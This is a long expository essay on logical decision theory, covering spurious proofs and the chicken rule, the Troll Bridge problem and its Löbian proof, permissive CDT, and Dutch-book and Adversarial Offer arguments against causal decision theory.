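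The new agent can still find spurious proofs. Suppose it faces the two bills, considers 10 before any lower amount, and tries the $10 bill first. PA proves "A = 10 → U = 10". PA can also prove that this implication is provable, so it proves that the agent takes the $10 and hence that A ≠ 5. PA therefore proves "A = 5 → U = 0" and every other implication about taking the $5. These spurious implications do no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome. Fallenstein corrects the claim that spurious implications are unprovable for such agents. The corrected claim is that either the agent gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious implications.

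*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* adds that a proof of optimality should hold both for agents with an explicit chicken rule and for those that work down from the best outcome. The proof needs only a strong enough assumption of consistency, not a special axiom for each decision problem. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Demski points out that the chicken rule remains useful to an evidential agent. Without it, an agent that could prove it will take one action would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected utility of any other.

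### Implication with the answer hidden

Several people have tried to filter out empty implications directly. One proposal from the discussion of the halting-oracle agent is to reject "A = a → U = u" if there is a shorter proof that A ≠ a, or that U = u regardless of the action. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system so that some proofs became longer. The test's result depends on how the axioms are written, which shouldn't affect whether taking $10 is better than taking $5.

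Another proposal is to accept only implications that are provable in PA without using the agent's code. This keeps the correct implications about the two bills and rules out the spurious ones. But Slepnev points out that the agent may have to find copies of itself in the world program. If it couldn't study its own code, it would fail to recognise disguised copies.

*pitfalls with proofs* attributes the weakness to the agent's willingness to go along with any proof that it will take a certain action. This fairly describes the agent with the two bills, whereas a chicken-playing agent takes an action if it finds a proof that it won't. But this diagnosis leaves open what an agent should believe about the actions it rejects.

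An agent that follows the chicken rule still uses material implication. The rule only keeps PA from proving the empty implications. Causal decision theory doesn't require the agent to be ignorant of what she will do, since it can evaluate an act that she is certain she won't perform.

One commenter on the halting-oracle post hoped that the rule also described counterfactual worlds. Since PA can't refute any action, adding "A = a" to PA gives a consistent theory for each a, and each of these theories might describe one such world. The commenter soon found this less interesting, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyze gives much the same result.

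These theories can also contain false theorems about PA itself. From the code of the chicken-playing agent, PA can prove that the agent takes the $5 only if PA refutes one of the two actions, since otherwise the agent finds the correct utilities and takes the $10. Adding "A = 5" therefore gives a theory that proves that PA refutes one of the agent's actions. This is false, and it has nothing to do with what would happen if somebody picked up a $5 bill. It doesn't affect the payoff in the problem with the two bills, but in the Troll Bridge problem the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic is faulty in this way.

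## Troll Bridge: does the repaired agent still reason badly?

Troll Bridge is a problem due to Sam Eisenstat, and Abram Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to get to the other side of a river. It can wade through the stream, which is a poor route, or it can use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. In the first version, the troll checks whether PA is consistent:

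- If the agent doesn't cross, U = 0.
- If the agent crosses and PA is consistent, U = 10.
- If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, U = −10.

The agent at the bridge is a proof-based agent that already has the repair for spurious proofs. It works down from the highest utility and takes the first action that PA proves to have that utility, so it starts by searching for a proof of "A = cross → U = 10". This search order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. The agent still doesn't cross, because PA proves "A = cross → U = −10". A program that always crossed would get 10, because PA is consistent.

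### The proof

Call that implication S. The following argument uses only the code of the agent and the world, so PA can carry it out:

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Now inspect the agent's code. PA easily proves that not crossing gives 0, so the agent's search never goes below 0. The agent therefore crosses only if PA proves "A = cross → U = 10" or "A = cross → U = 0".
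4. Together with S, either implication gives crossing two different utilities. So PA proves A ≠ cross.
5. PA then proves every implication from crossing, including "A = cross → U = 10". PA can verify that it proves this one, and that the agent crosses when it finds such a proof. So PA also proves A = cross.
6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. So if PA proves S, then crossing does imply −10. That is, PA has proved □S→S.
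8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Demski's post leaves out the fifth step, which a commenter supplied. Another commenter noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The order of steps above avoids this problem because S already contains the supposition as its "if" part.

The agent now has a proof that crossing gives −10 and a proof that not crossing gives 0. If PA is consistent, the agent has no proof that crossing gives anything better, so it doesn't cross.

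S is true only because the agent stays off the bridge, just as "A = 10 → U = 0" was true only because the agent left the $10 bill behind. But unlike in the five-and-ten problem, PA can't refute the action here. It proves exactly one utility for each action, as the chicken rule is meant to ensure, but the utility it proves for crossing looks wrong.

### Refusing to cross and being sure of disaster

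Demski doesn't fault this agent for staying off the bridge. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that it is, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that crossing is safe.

He objects to what the agent believes would happen if it crossed. It is certain that the bridge would explode, when one would expect it not to know. It also seems to reason as if it could control whether PA is consistent, since it treats PA's inconsistency as a consequence of crossing.

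Once an agent is able to take risks, a strange belief about an action can do harm even if the agent is right to avoid the action anyway.

### An agent that can take a gamble

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to statements, and assigns zero to anything it can disprove in its logic. If it assigns probability p to the bridge blowing up, the expected utility of crossing is 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is above 0 whenever p is below one half. If the explosion has a utility of only −0.000001, crossing is better whenever p is below about 99.99999%. An agent that is fairly confident in its own logic should therefore cross.

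Demski gives the agent these rules:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(don't cross) = 0, don't cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if there is a tie.

The first two rules together form a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Let S again be "A = cross → U = −10". Suppose the agent's logic proves S and the agent crosses. If P(cross) was above zero, the agent's expected utility for crossing was −10, so the comparison of utilities can't have led it to cross. It must have crossed because P(cross) was zero. The troll then blows up the bridge, so S is true. This shows that if S is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem S is provable. The agent therefore assigns −10 to crossing and doesn't cross.

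The argument works for a loss of any size. If the loss is 0.000001 instead of 10, the agent is certain that it will lose 0.000001 if it crosses, so it still refuses. It never weighs the small risk against the gain of 10, because it has concluded that there is no chance of the gain. The evidential agent seems to be making a plain mistake, whereas the purely logical agent's refusal could at least be defended on the grounds that it had no proof of safety.

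The rule for ties isn't essential either. If the agent crosses when there is a tie, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, and the proof works as before.

Real reasoners' beliefs don't fit perfectly with logic, but Demski thinks the Troll Bridge argument still applies to them, because an agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds, and this proof is short. One reader objected that Löb's theorem shouldn't apply to a limited search, which can establish only finitely many things. Demski pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches, but added that the argument then needs further assumptions, since a limited search might not find the right proof.

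### Crossing for practice

It is tempting to think that the agent should just try the bridge and see. If it crossed at random now and then, it would find out that the bridge holds. But the troll objects to any crossing that isn't motivated by crossing being a good idea, and a random crossing isn't. Demski argues that random exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and lists the steps between them:

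- Take an action if you prove that you won't take it.
- Take an action if you give it probability zero.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

A troll that punishes crossing under the chicken rule can therefore reasonably punish exploration as well. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 in some round, but crosses anyway. It knew that crossing was worth less than staying, so it must have been exploring or have given crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge in either case, so crossing does yield −10. The agent can thus prove that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem it can prove outright that crossing yields −10.

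A simple learner that never reasons about proofs can also do badly against a troll that punishes exploration. If it starts by believing that the bridge is dangerous, it crosses only when it explores, gets blown up each time, and never changes its mind. But if it starts by believing that the bridge is safe, it crosses and keeps getting 10. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says that in a real Troll Bridge problem, the agent must fail whatever it believes at the start. There must also be a sense in which the agent could cross safely if only it would. A troll that blew up everyone without a record of successful crossings would defeat all learners, but nobody could build such a record, so staying away would not be foolish.

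The result is most frustrating when the agent uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market in which traders bet on them. The price of a sentence is its probability, and prices come to agree with proofs because traders who bet against proofs lose money. Demski claims that such an agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 in every round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then stop crossing when it finds the Löbian proof.

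He had sketched the argument in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), for an agent that uses an early stage of the market to choose a policy for acting on later prices. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring. Suppose the market has a proof by the early stage that crossing in a given round leads to an explosion, and the agent crosses in that round. If the round is late enough, the prices will already reflect the proof, so the agent must be exploring and the bridge explodes. The agent can then use Löb's theorem as before. Choosing the policy at an even earlier stage only delays the problem, as long as that stage gets later as the rounds go on.

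This version is less secure than the others. Demski said he hadn't checked the sketch in detail. A commenter who didn't believe it asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth were determined that the agent should cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to one as soon as a sentence is proved, the proof would wipe that trader out at once. He conceded that the argument might be blocked if prices instead move towards one quickly but not instantly.

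### Short proofs and real consequences

Troll Bridge grew out of an attempt to use proof length to pick out the real consequences among the provable ones. At a decision theory workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "B→A" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "B→not A", then A is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of B, written cf(A|B).

The conjecture is more plausible than it may sound because it doesn't apply to the most obvious vacuous truths. If PA has a short proof that B is false, then "B→A" and "B→not A" both have short proofs. Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture supports neither conditional. Garrabrant had no formal definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence", so he relied on examples and people's intuitions about them. He also left "much shorter" undefined, because most definitions seemed arbitrary and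 he thought the exact choice didn't matter much. The participants expected to refute the conjecture quickly, failed repeatedly, and named it the "Trolljecture".

Eisenstat then refuted it. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA proves "A = 1 → U = 0", as follows:

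1. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "A = 1 and U ≠ 0".
2. In T, the payoff isn't 0 although the agent takes action 1, so PA must be consistent.
3. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
4. PA can verify that it proves this, so it also proves A = 1, and hence U = 10.
5. T's extra axiom is therefore already a theorem of PA. Since PA is consistent, so is T.
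6. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that.
7. So T is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes "A = 1 and U ≠ 0". This is the same as proving "A = 1 → U = 0".

PA has no proof at all of "A = 1 → U ≠ 0", because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially, and it would take action 1 and get 0. So the conjecture implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Intuitively, PA would still be consistent and the agent would get 10.

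A defender might object to comparing a proof with the absence of one. Eisenstat answers with an agent that searches only proofs up to some length n. PA can then prove "A = 1 → U = 10" by tracing the agent's computation to show that it takes action 2. But this proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof of "A = 1 → U = 0" grows only in proportion to log n, so for large n the misleading proof is far shorter.

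Eisenstat blames the third step of the argument, which infers from the agent's action that its search must have succeeded. Since the search causes the action, this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but an intervention in a causal model would block it, and Eisenstat concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good counterpart to intervention. The Troll Bridge proof contains the same backward inference, at the step that uses the agent's code to infer in PA why it crossed.

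*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding the premises people have in mind. From "PA is consistent" and "A = 1", a very short proof gives U = 10 just by reading the world program. These premises contradict the agent's code, so U = 0 follows from them too, but apparently only by a longer proof that goes through Gödel's theorem. Comparing proof lengths then gives the right answer. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. The idea still has some appeal, and *Counterfactual Induction* builds a variant of logical induction around it.

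### Worlds where arithmetic has failed

Fallenstein had found a similar case, which shows more clearly where the agent's certainty comes from. Action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. PA proves only truths, so an agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But the agent that works down from the best outcome takes action 2.

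To see why, suppose PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent would take action 1 only if PA also proved that it leads to one of the other two outcomes. PA would then have proved two different outcomes for action 1, so it would have proved that the agent doesn't take it. Taking action 1 would then lead to the worst outcome. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

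A model of PA is any structure that satisfies PA's axioms. The ordinary numbers are one model, but others contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. PA proves a statement if and only if the statement is true in every model. So when the agent looks for a proof of "A = 1 → U = u", it is in effect checking whether U = u in every model where it takes action 1.

The agent doesn't take action 1 in the ordinary numbers. The chicken rule guarantees that it does in some model, but only because PA appears to refute action 1 there. One of that model's extra "numbers" counts as a proof, although no real proof exists. So the agent judges action 1 entirely by models like this, and these are exactly the models where action 1 is punished. The agent at the bridge is in the same position, since it crosses only in models where PA appears to be inconsistent.

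Fallenstein contrasts this with a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. In that problem, the agent can't prove anything useful about either action, so it takes its default action. It may choose badly, but the lack of proofs is a warning that it doesn't know what its actions lead to. In the earlier problem, there is no such warning, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. An agent that reasons in a stronger theory than PA can escape that problem, but one can construct a matching problem for the stronger theory.

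### Is the reasoning really bad?

One commenter on Demski's post thought the agent's argument seems sane if worded differently. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge will blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She therefore expects to bungle them if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. This is a bad way to choose a move, because she should work out where the move leads before judging whether only a poor player would make it.

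The commenter pointed out that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be wary of moves that tempt her on bad days. Demski conceded that expecting further mistakes after a foolish-looking move is sensible, as long as she has some reason to think the move foolish apart from the mistakes she expects to follow it. He also conceded that the purely logical agent might be reasoning sensibly by this standard, since it never takes risks and knows in advance that it can't prove the bridge is safe. But he thinks the probabilistic agent's reasoning is completely circular, because the agent has no prior reason to think that crossing is foolish, let alone to be 100% sure of it.

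A different defence is that the agent is right about itself. Anyone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed, and should expect an explosion. Another commenter accepted this but thought the agent shouldn't consider it while deciding, because whether its logic is consistent determines what it does, and not the other way round. Demski agrees, but reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think it makes perfect sense for the agent to regard itself as controlling whether PA is consistent. He thinks the strength of Troll Bridge as an objection to their theory depends almost entirely on whether that is reasonable. The probabilistic version seems to count against them, because however one describes the agent's attitude to PA, the agent gives up 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

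A reader named Stuart objected to the set-up, noting that the proof seems to depend on what the agent does when its search finds nothing. If its default is to cross, crossing no longer shows that it proved anything. Demski answered that it would be worrying if an agent's sanity depended on its default action, and that the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent acts by default. The agent would then no longer seem to control PA, but it would still reject crossing for a circular reason. The default makes no difference for an agent that considers every utility for both actions, because PA always proves that not crossing gives 0, so the agent never reaches its default.

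Changing the troll to suit the agent may seem unfair. One critic argued that if crossing for a "dumb reason" just means crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, then practically every agent fails. Demski accepts that such a troll would prove nothing, because it would assume from the start that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions. He thinks the troll should punish something that supporters of the theory being tested would themselves consider a fault. An inconsistent logic is clearly a fault by the standards of someone who chooses by proofs, but exploration is less obviously a fault, so the versions with exploring agents are more open to the charge of unfairness.

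The same critic suggested that a sensible agent would think "I'm generally reasonable, so I'll be fine" and stop reasoning there. Demski objected that this is evidential reasoning within conveniently placed limits, and that something has to decide where to put them. The agent would have to stop before it found a short proof, but its beliefs need time to become reliable. Treating proofs as slightly less than certain raises a similar problem. The added doubt may happen to block the argument, but the agent's decisions would then get worse if its logic improved.

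Another reader doubted that the problem is well-posed. He argued that if PA is consistent, an agent that crosses can't also have proved that crossing gives −10, so the proof starts from contradictory suppositions and could establish anything. He offered a parody with "1 = 2" in place of "U = −10". But a proof can start from any supposition, as long as its conclusion stays conditional on it. The parody fails because Löb's theorem requires the conclusion that 1 = 2, and if the agent crosses after proving that crossing implies 1 = 2, it follows only that PA proves 1 = 2. In the original argument, the required conclusion does follow, because the troll makes U equal −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The argument is therefore an ordinary use of Löb's theorem, and someone who dislikes the result has to object to how the agent chooses.

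### The real Smoking Lesion

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, the agent may have a hidden fault that makes one action more likely and also leads to harm. In the smoking lesion problem, the fault is a lesion that causes cancer, and people who have it tend to smoke. In Troll Bridge, the fault is an inconsistent logic, which can prove that the agent should cross, and the harm comes from the troll. In both cases, the agent avoids the action because taking it would be a sign of the fault.

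In the original Smoking Lesion problem, an evidentialist can reply that the smoker has already learned from her craving most of what she would learn from her decision. The agent at the bridge can't make this reply. It can't prove that its logic is consistent, however closely it studies its own code, so crossing would always give it new evidence about whether it is. Demski, who has often defended EDT against objections of this kind, says that his defences don't work here.

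Troll Bridge is also the harder case for EDT, because what crossing indicates depends on how the agent reasons. Smokers get cancer more often regardless of what any particular smoker thinks. But crossing is a sign of faulty logic only because the agent's reasoning stops it from crossing in every other case. If the agent were disposed to cross after weighing the risk, crossing would not be evidence of a fault.

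Every version of the problem relies on some form of the chicken rule, so one response is to give up the rule. That would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Demski also considers that there may be another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps through a full account of counterfactuals about an agent's own output, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard, so that any reasoner has to accept being vulnerable to it. Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for CDT, in a broad sense that covers any theory with its own counterfactuals, causal or not. Such an agent could prove "A = cross → U = −10" and still judge that if it were to cross, it would get 10.

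## Whether counterfactual and conditional values may differ

To cross the bridge, an agent needs counterfactuals that its proofs don't determine. Demski resisted this solution for a long time because he couldn't see what would make a counterfactual about a program's output correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he says he eventually realised that Eisenstat wasn't asking for correct ones. Probability theory only excludes certain combinations of beliefs, such as giving 70% to rain and 70% to no rain, and leaves open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise impose only a few rules of coherence and otherwise let agents believe almost anything about what would happen if they acted differently.

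### A theory with one axiom

Demski calls the most lenient theory of this kind "permissive CDT". It adds cf(A|B) to the agent's language as a basic expression, without defining it by possible worlds, causal models or proofs. It has one required axiom:

cf(A|B) and B together imply A.

If an agent believes it would get 10 by crossing, and it crosses, it must get 10. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. Demski allows further axioms, provided they still permit two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

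The agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual value. It has no chicken rule, and it experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than the value it loses by experimenting. Demski prefers this to forced exploration, because an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

Suppose the permissive agent has proved "A = cross → U = −10" and crosses anyway. In the original Troll Bridge argument, only a fault in the agent's logic or the chicken rule could explain such a crossing. Here, the agent may have crossed because it judged that it would get 10. The axiom doesn't let it infer cf(U = −10 | A = cross) from the proved implication, so the proof needn't lower the value it gives to crossing. Crossing therefore doesn't indicate a fault, and the explosion no longer follows. Without that step, the derivation of □S→S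 fails, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The theory permits crossing but doesn't require it. An agent that starts out convinced that the bridge would explode if it crossed can refuse to cross forever without violating the axiom.

The axiom allows just as much freedom in Newcomb's problem. In a small version, the open box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw one-boxing. An agent takes both boxes and gets $1. By the axiom, she can't believe that two-boxing would have paid any other amount. But "she takes one box" is false, so the axiom doesn't restrict what she believes about one-boxing. She may think it would have paid nothing, as a causal decision theorist does, or $10. Demski thinks this is too much freedom, because it lets a bookmaker take money from her.

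### A ticket to Aleppo

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. Demski claims that a bookmaker can make one against any agent who gives an action a counterfactual value different from its conditional value, as long as the agent gives the action nonzero probability. The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks. Demski again uses "CDT" in the broad sense that includes non-causal counterfactuals.

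Death in Damascus makes a convenient example, with survival again worth 10 and death 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Death's appointment book is always right. The traveller thinks it equally likely that she will go to either city. Each city then has a counterfactual value of 5 and a conditional value of 0. The bets go as follows:

1. Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers her a ticket for 2. It counts only if she goes to Aleppo. If she dies there, it pays her 5, and if she survives, she owes 5.
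2. She doesn't think that buying a ticket affects where Death is waiting, so she values it by her ordinary probabilities. There is a probability of one half that she goes to Aleppo, and if she goes there, she dies. The ticket is worth 2.50, and she buys it.
3. As she chooses a city, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 1. She now has four options, and she compares them by their counterfactual values.
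4. When she considers Aleppo, she gives survival and death equal chances, so the ticket seems worthless. When she considers Damascus, the ticket doesn't count. She therefore sells it whichever city she chooses.

With the price of the ticket included, her options look like this:

| Option | Value she calculates | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo, keep the ticket | 3 | 3 |
| Aleppo, sell the ticket | 4 | −1 |
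| Damascus, keep the ticket | 3 | −2 |
| Damascus, sell the ticket | 4 | −1 |

She ends up with −1 in either city, when she could have had 0 by refusing to bet. Her opinion about the book may shift while she deliberates, but she still loses, because some option that includes selling the ticket is always better than keeping it. If she goes to Damascus, selling is always better by 1. Keeping the ticket and going to Aleppo is worth 3 at any probabilities, and some option that includes a sale is always worth at least 4.

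The same method works for other decisions. The bookmaker writes a ticket on the difference between an action's counterfactual value and its actual payoff. In advance, the agent expects a profit equal to the gap between the action's counterfactual and conditional values, multiplied by the probability that she takes the action. When she comes to act, she calculates counterfactually that the expected difference is zero, so she sells the ticket for any positive price.

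A traveller with foresight might refuse the ticket because she knows she will sell it at a loss. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski's earlier version of the argument, answers this objection with two bets. When she chooses a city, she can add a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she lives. She calculates counterfactually that the bet has an expected profit of 0.50, so she takes it. Once she has acted, she is sure that she will die, so she accepts 0.50 for a promise to pay 3 if she lives. The two bets together cost her 0.50. Foresight doesn't help, because the bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not she took the first.

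The same change fixes the bets on Aleppo. Suppose the bookmaker will pay her 1 for a ticket even if she doesn't own one, in which case she takes on the obligation to pay out on it, and she foresees that she will accept. Without a ticket, she expects to lose 1.50 on that sale, since she would receive 1 for an obligation that costs her 2.50 on average. If she buys a ticket first, she loses only 1, so foreseeing the sale now gives her a reason to buy.

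### What the bets assume

The argument applies only to actions with positive probability. If the traveller were certain that she wouldn't go to Aleppo, the conditional value of going would be undefined and the ticket would be worthless. If she thought there was a 1% chance that she would go, a ticket on a gap of 5 would be worth 0.05 to her. Demski therefore thinks that a reasoner with limited resources can tolerate a larger gap for an action she is unlikely to take.

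A committed two-boxer may say she is certain of what she will do. If so, the argument doesn't constrain the value she assigns to one-boxing. Demski replies that a decision theory should give good advice to agents in general, and that most agents are at least a little unsure of their own choices.

One commenter objected that the source of this uncertainty matters. Suppose an agent always intends to take the best action and takes another only by a random slip. A ticket on the other action has value only because she might slip. If she acts as intended, the ticket is worthless and selling it is no mistake. If she slips, she may keep it. Demski replies that CDT would still advise her to sell in both cases. That advice may be faulty, but an agent who doesn't follow it when she slips isn't certain to lose money.

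The bets also mustn't change the decision they are about. A reader of the earlier version illustrated this problem with an agent choosing between a path worth 0 and a path worth −10. The agent would take the worse path only if it had been hit by a cosmic ray, which would cost it a further 1,000. To profit from the agent's beliefs about the worse path, the bookmaker seems to need a bet large enough to make that path attractive. But then taking it is no longer a sign of damage, and the counterfactual and conditional values no longer differ. Demski responded by shrinking the bets. With an initial stake of a millionth of a unit, the agent keeps to the better path and still loses 0.9 millionths of a unit.

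A causal theorist might also defend the traveller's change of mind by saying that she has learned which city she is going to. Demski points out that she makes no new observation between the two offers. If she were responding to real information, some of what she might learn should lead her to keep the ticket, but she sells it in every case.

These assumptions are fairly mild for an agent who is undecided, so the argument is strong in cases like Death in Damascus but weak against a confident two-boxer. The bookmaker exploits the fact that the agent assesses a counterfactual differently before and after adding the act to its beliefs. These are the same two assessments that the collapse lemma separates.

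Demski concludes only that agents' counterfactual values should equal their conditional values, not that agents should calculate by EDT. If an agent at the bridge has counterfactual and conditional values for crossing that are both 10, a bookmaker has no difference to exploit, however the agent arrived at those values. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory, came to agree that the two values should match.

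### Buying a box that is probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a decision, called Adversarial Offer, in which a causal decision theorist voluntarily makes a choice that loses money on average. A seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer who cares only about her average winnings may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she was predicted not to buy. The buyer and seller both think the prediction is 75% likely to be right.

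Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3. Her expected gain is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an EDT agent would buy nothing.

CDT tells her to buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted the first box and the second box, and let p₀ be her probability that the seller predicted no purchase. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to one, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The buyer can't affect the contents now, so the causal value of buying the better box is at least:

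½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50

As soon as she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

A second scenario turns this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes the prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, and she knows she will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20, although declining both offers would have cost her nothing. Even someone who used EDT on Monday would pay if she knew she would switch to CDT on Tuesday.

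Demski's method can exploit a gap between counterfactual and conditional values in any decision where the agent is unsure what she will do, but it requires extra bets. Adversarial Offer is only one problem, but the agent loses through the decision itself, so there is no side bet that could have changed the decision. Adversarial Offer also works against an agent who is certain which box she will take, as long as she was less certain when she made the choice.

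### Can a causalist keep the money?

The seller can't exploit a buyer whom nobody can predict, but predicting slightly better than chance is enough. If the prediction is right with probability ½ + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) works. At 55% accuracy, the seller can put in $2.10. The buyer thinks the better box is worth at least $1.05, but the one she takes contains only 94.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that has reportedly won 61% more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it has lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, the prediction can be perfect.

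Tossing a coin would help if the seller couldn't foresee how it landed. But CDT never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two boxes, and an extra cent in one box may be enough to break a tie. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if they see one. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so CDT advises against it.

Some causalists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure she will make it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If she is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is sure she will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying either looks better.

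Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, defends a version of this idea against a related case from Ahmed. An agent can press a button, which costs her $1 if a predictor foresaw that she would press it and earns her $1 if not. She can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. She trusts the predictor, so she will take the bet. Pressing and then betting loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was, yet CDT seems to recommend pressing if she starts out thinking that the predictor expected her not to press.

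Schwarz replies that the agent's initial opinion shouldn't settle the matter, because it changes as she deliberates. Once she takes the later bet into account, there are three stable states of mind. She expects −$0.50 if she is set on pressing, $0 if she is evenly undecided, and $0.50 if she is set on not pressing. Schwarz thinks an agent following CDT should choose the best of these, so she doesn't press and avoids the certain loss. This answers Ahmed's case, but it doesn't help the buyer in Adversarial Offer, because buying nothing isn't a stable state there.

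Another reply concerns the Monday offer. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices like those of another person. Two rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can do worse than they could have done together, and so can one person who chooses rationally at two different times. Schwarz accepts some surprising consequences. In a Newcomb problem followed by a bet on the predictor's accuracy, his favoured version of CDT tells the agent to take one box and bet that the prediction was accurate. She expects $125, although she knows that taking both boxes and making the opposite bet would get her $175.

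Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that a change of perspective can be reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist's preference changes after the prediction because she can no longer influence what the boxes contain. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made the prediction on Sunday. Schwarz's principle still seems to explain Monday's payment, because $0.20 is the least the buyer can lose if she is going to buy a box on Tuesday. But it doesn't justify Tuesday's purchase, which remains the harder problem for causalists.

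Causalists could defend declining the boxes by changing how they treat risk. In a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that is much like Adversarial Offer, CDT recommends a gamble over a safe option. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) shows that CDT recommends the gamble only if the agent is indifferent to risk. A causalist can therefore either adopt a risk-averse version of CDT or reject the preference for safety as irrational.

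Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a similar change themselves. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one where the first box is probably empty and another where the second is, and judge each option by its worst case. She would then buy nothing, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by the same amount whatever the closed box contains. This seems the most promising reply for someone who wants to keep two-boxing, though they would have to give up the idea that an agent should maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

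Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, raises a general doubt about judging theories by how much money they make. He points out that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case in which the first does better on average and another in which the second does. He gives a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory earns the most everywhere. Their narrower complaint is that the buyer could have walked away without losing anything.

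### Learning from one box

If experience brought counterfactual values into line with conditional ones, a permissive agent would lose money to the bookmaker only for a while. Demski tests this by letting the agent play the small Newcomb problem many times. The agent's beliefs come from a logical-induction market, in which traders bet on what each action would pay. Let P be the probability that it takes one box in the current round. Two hypotheses about the counterfactual values compete:

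| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10P | 1 + 10P |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

On the physical hypothesis, the contents of the closed box don't depend on the choice, so taking both boxes is always better by 1. On the logical hypothesis, the prediction changes with the choice.

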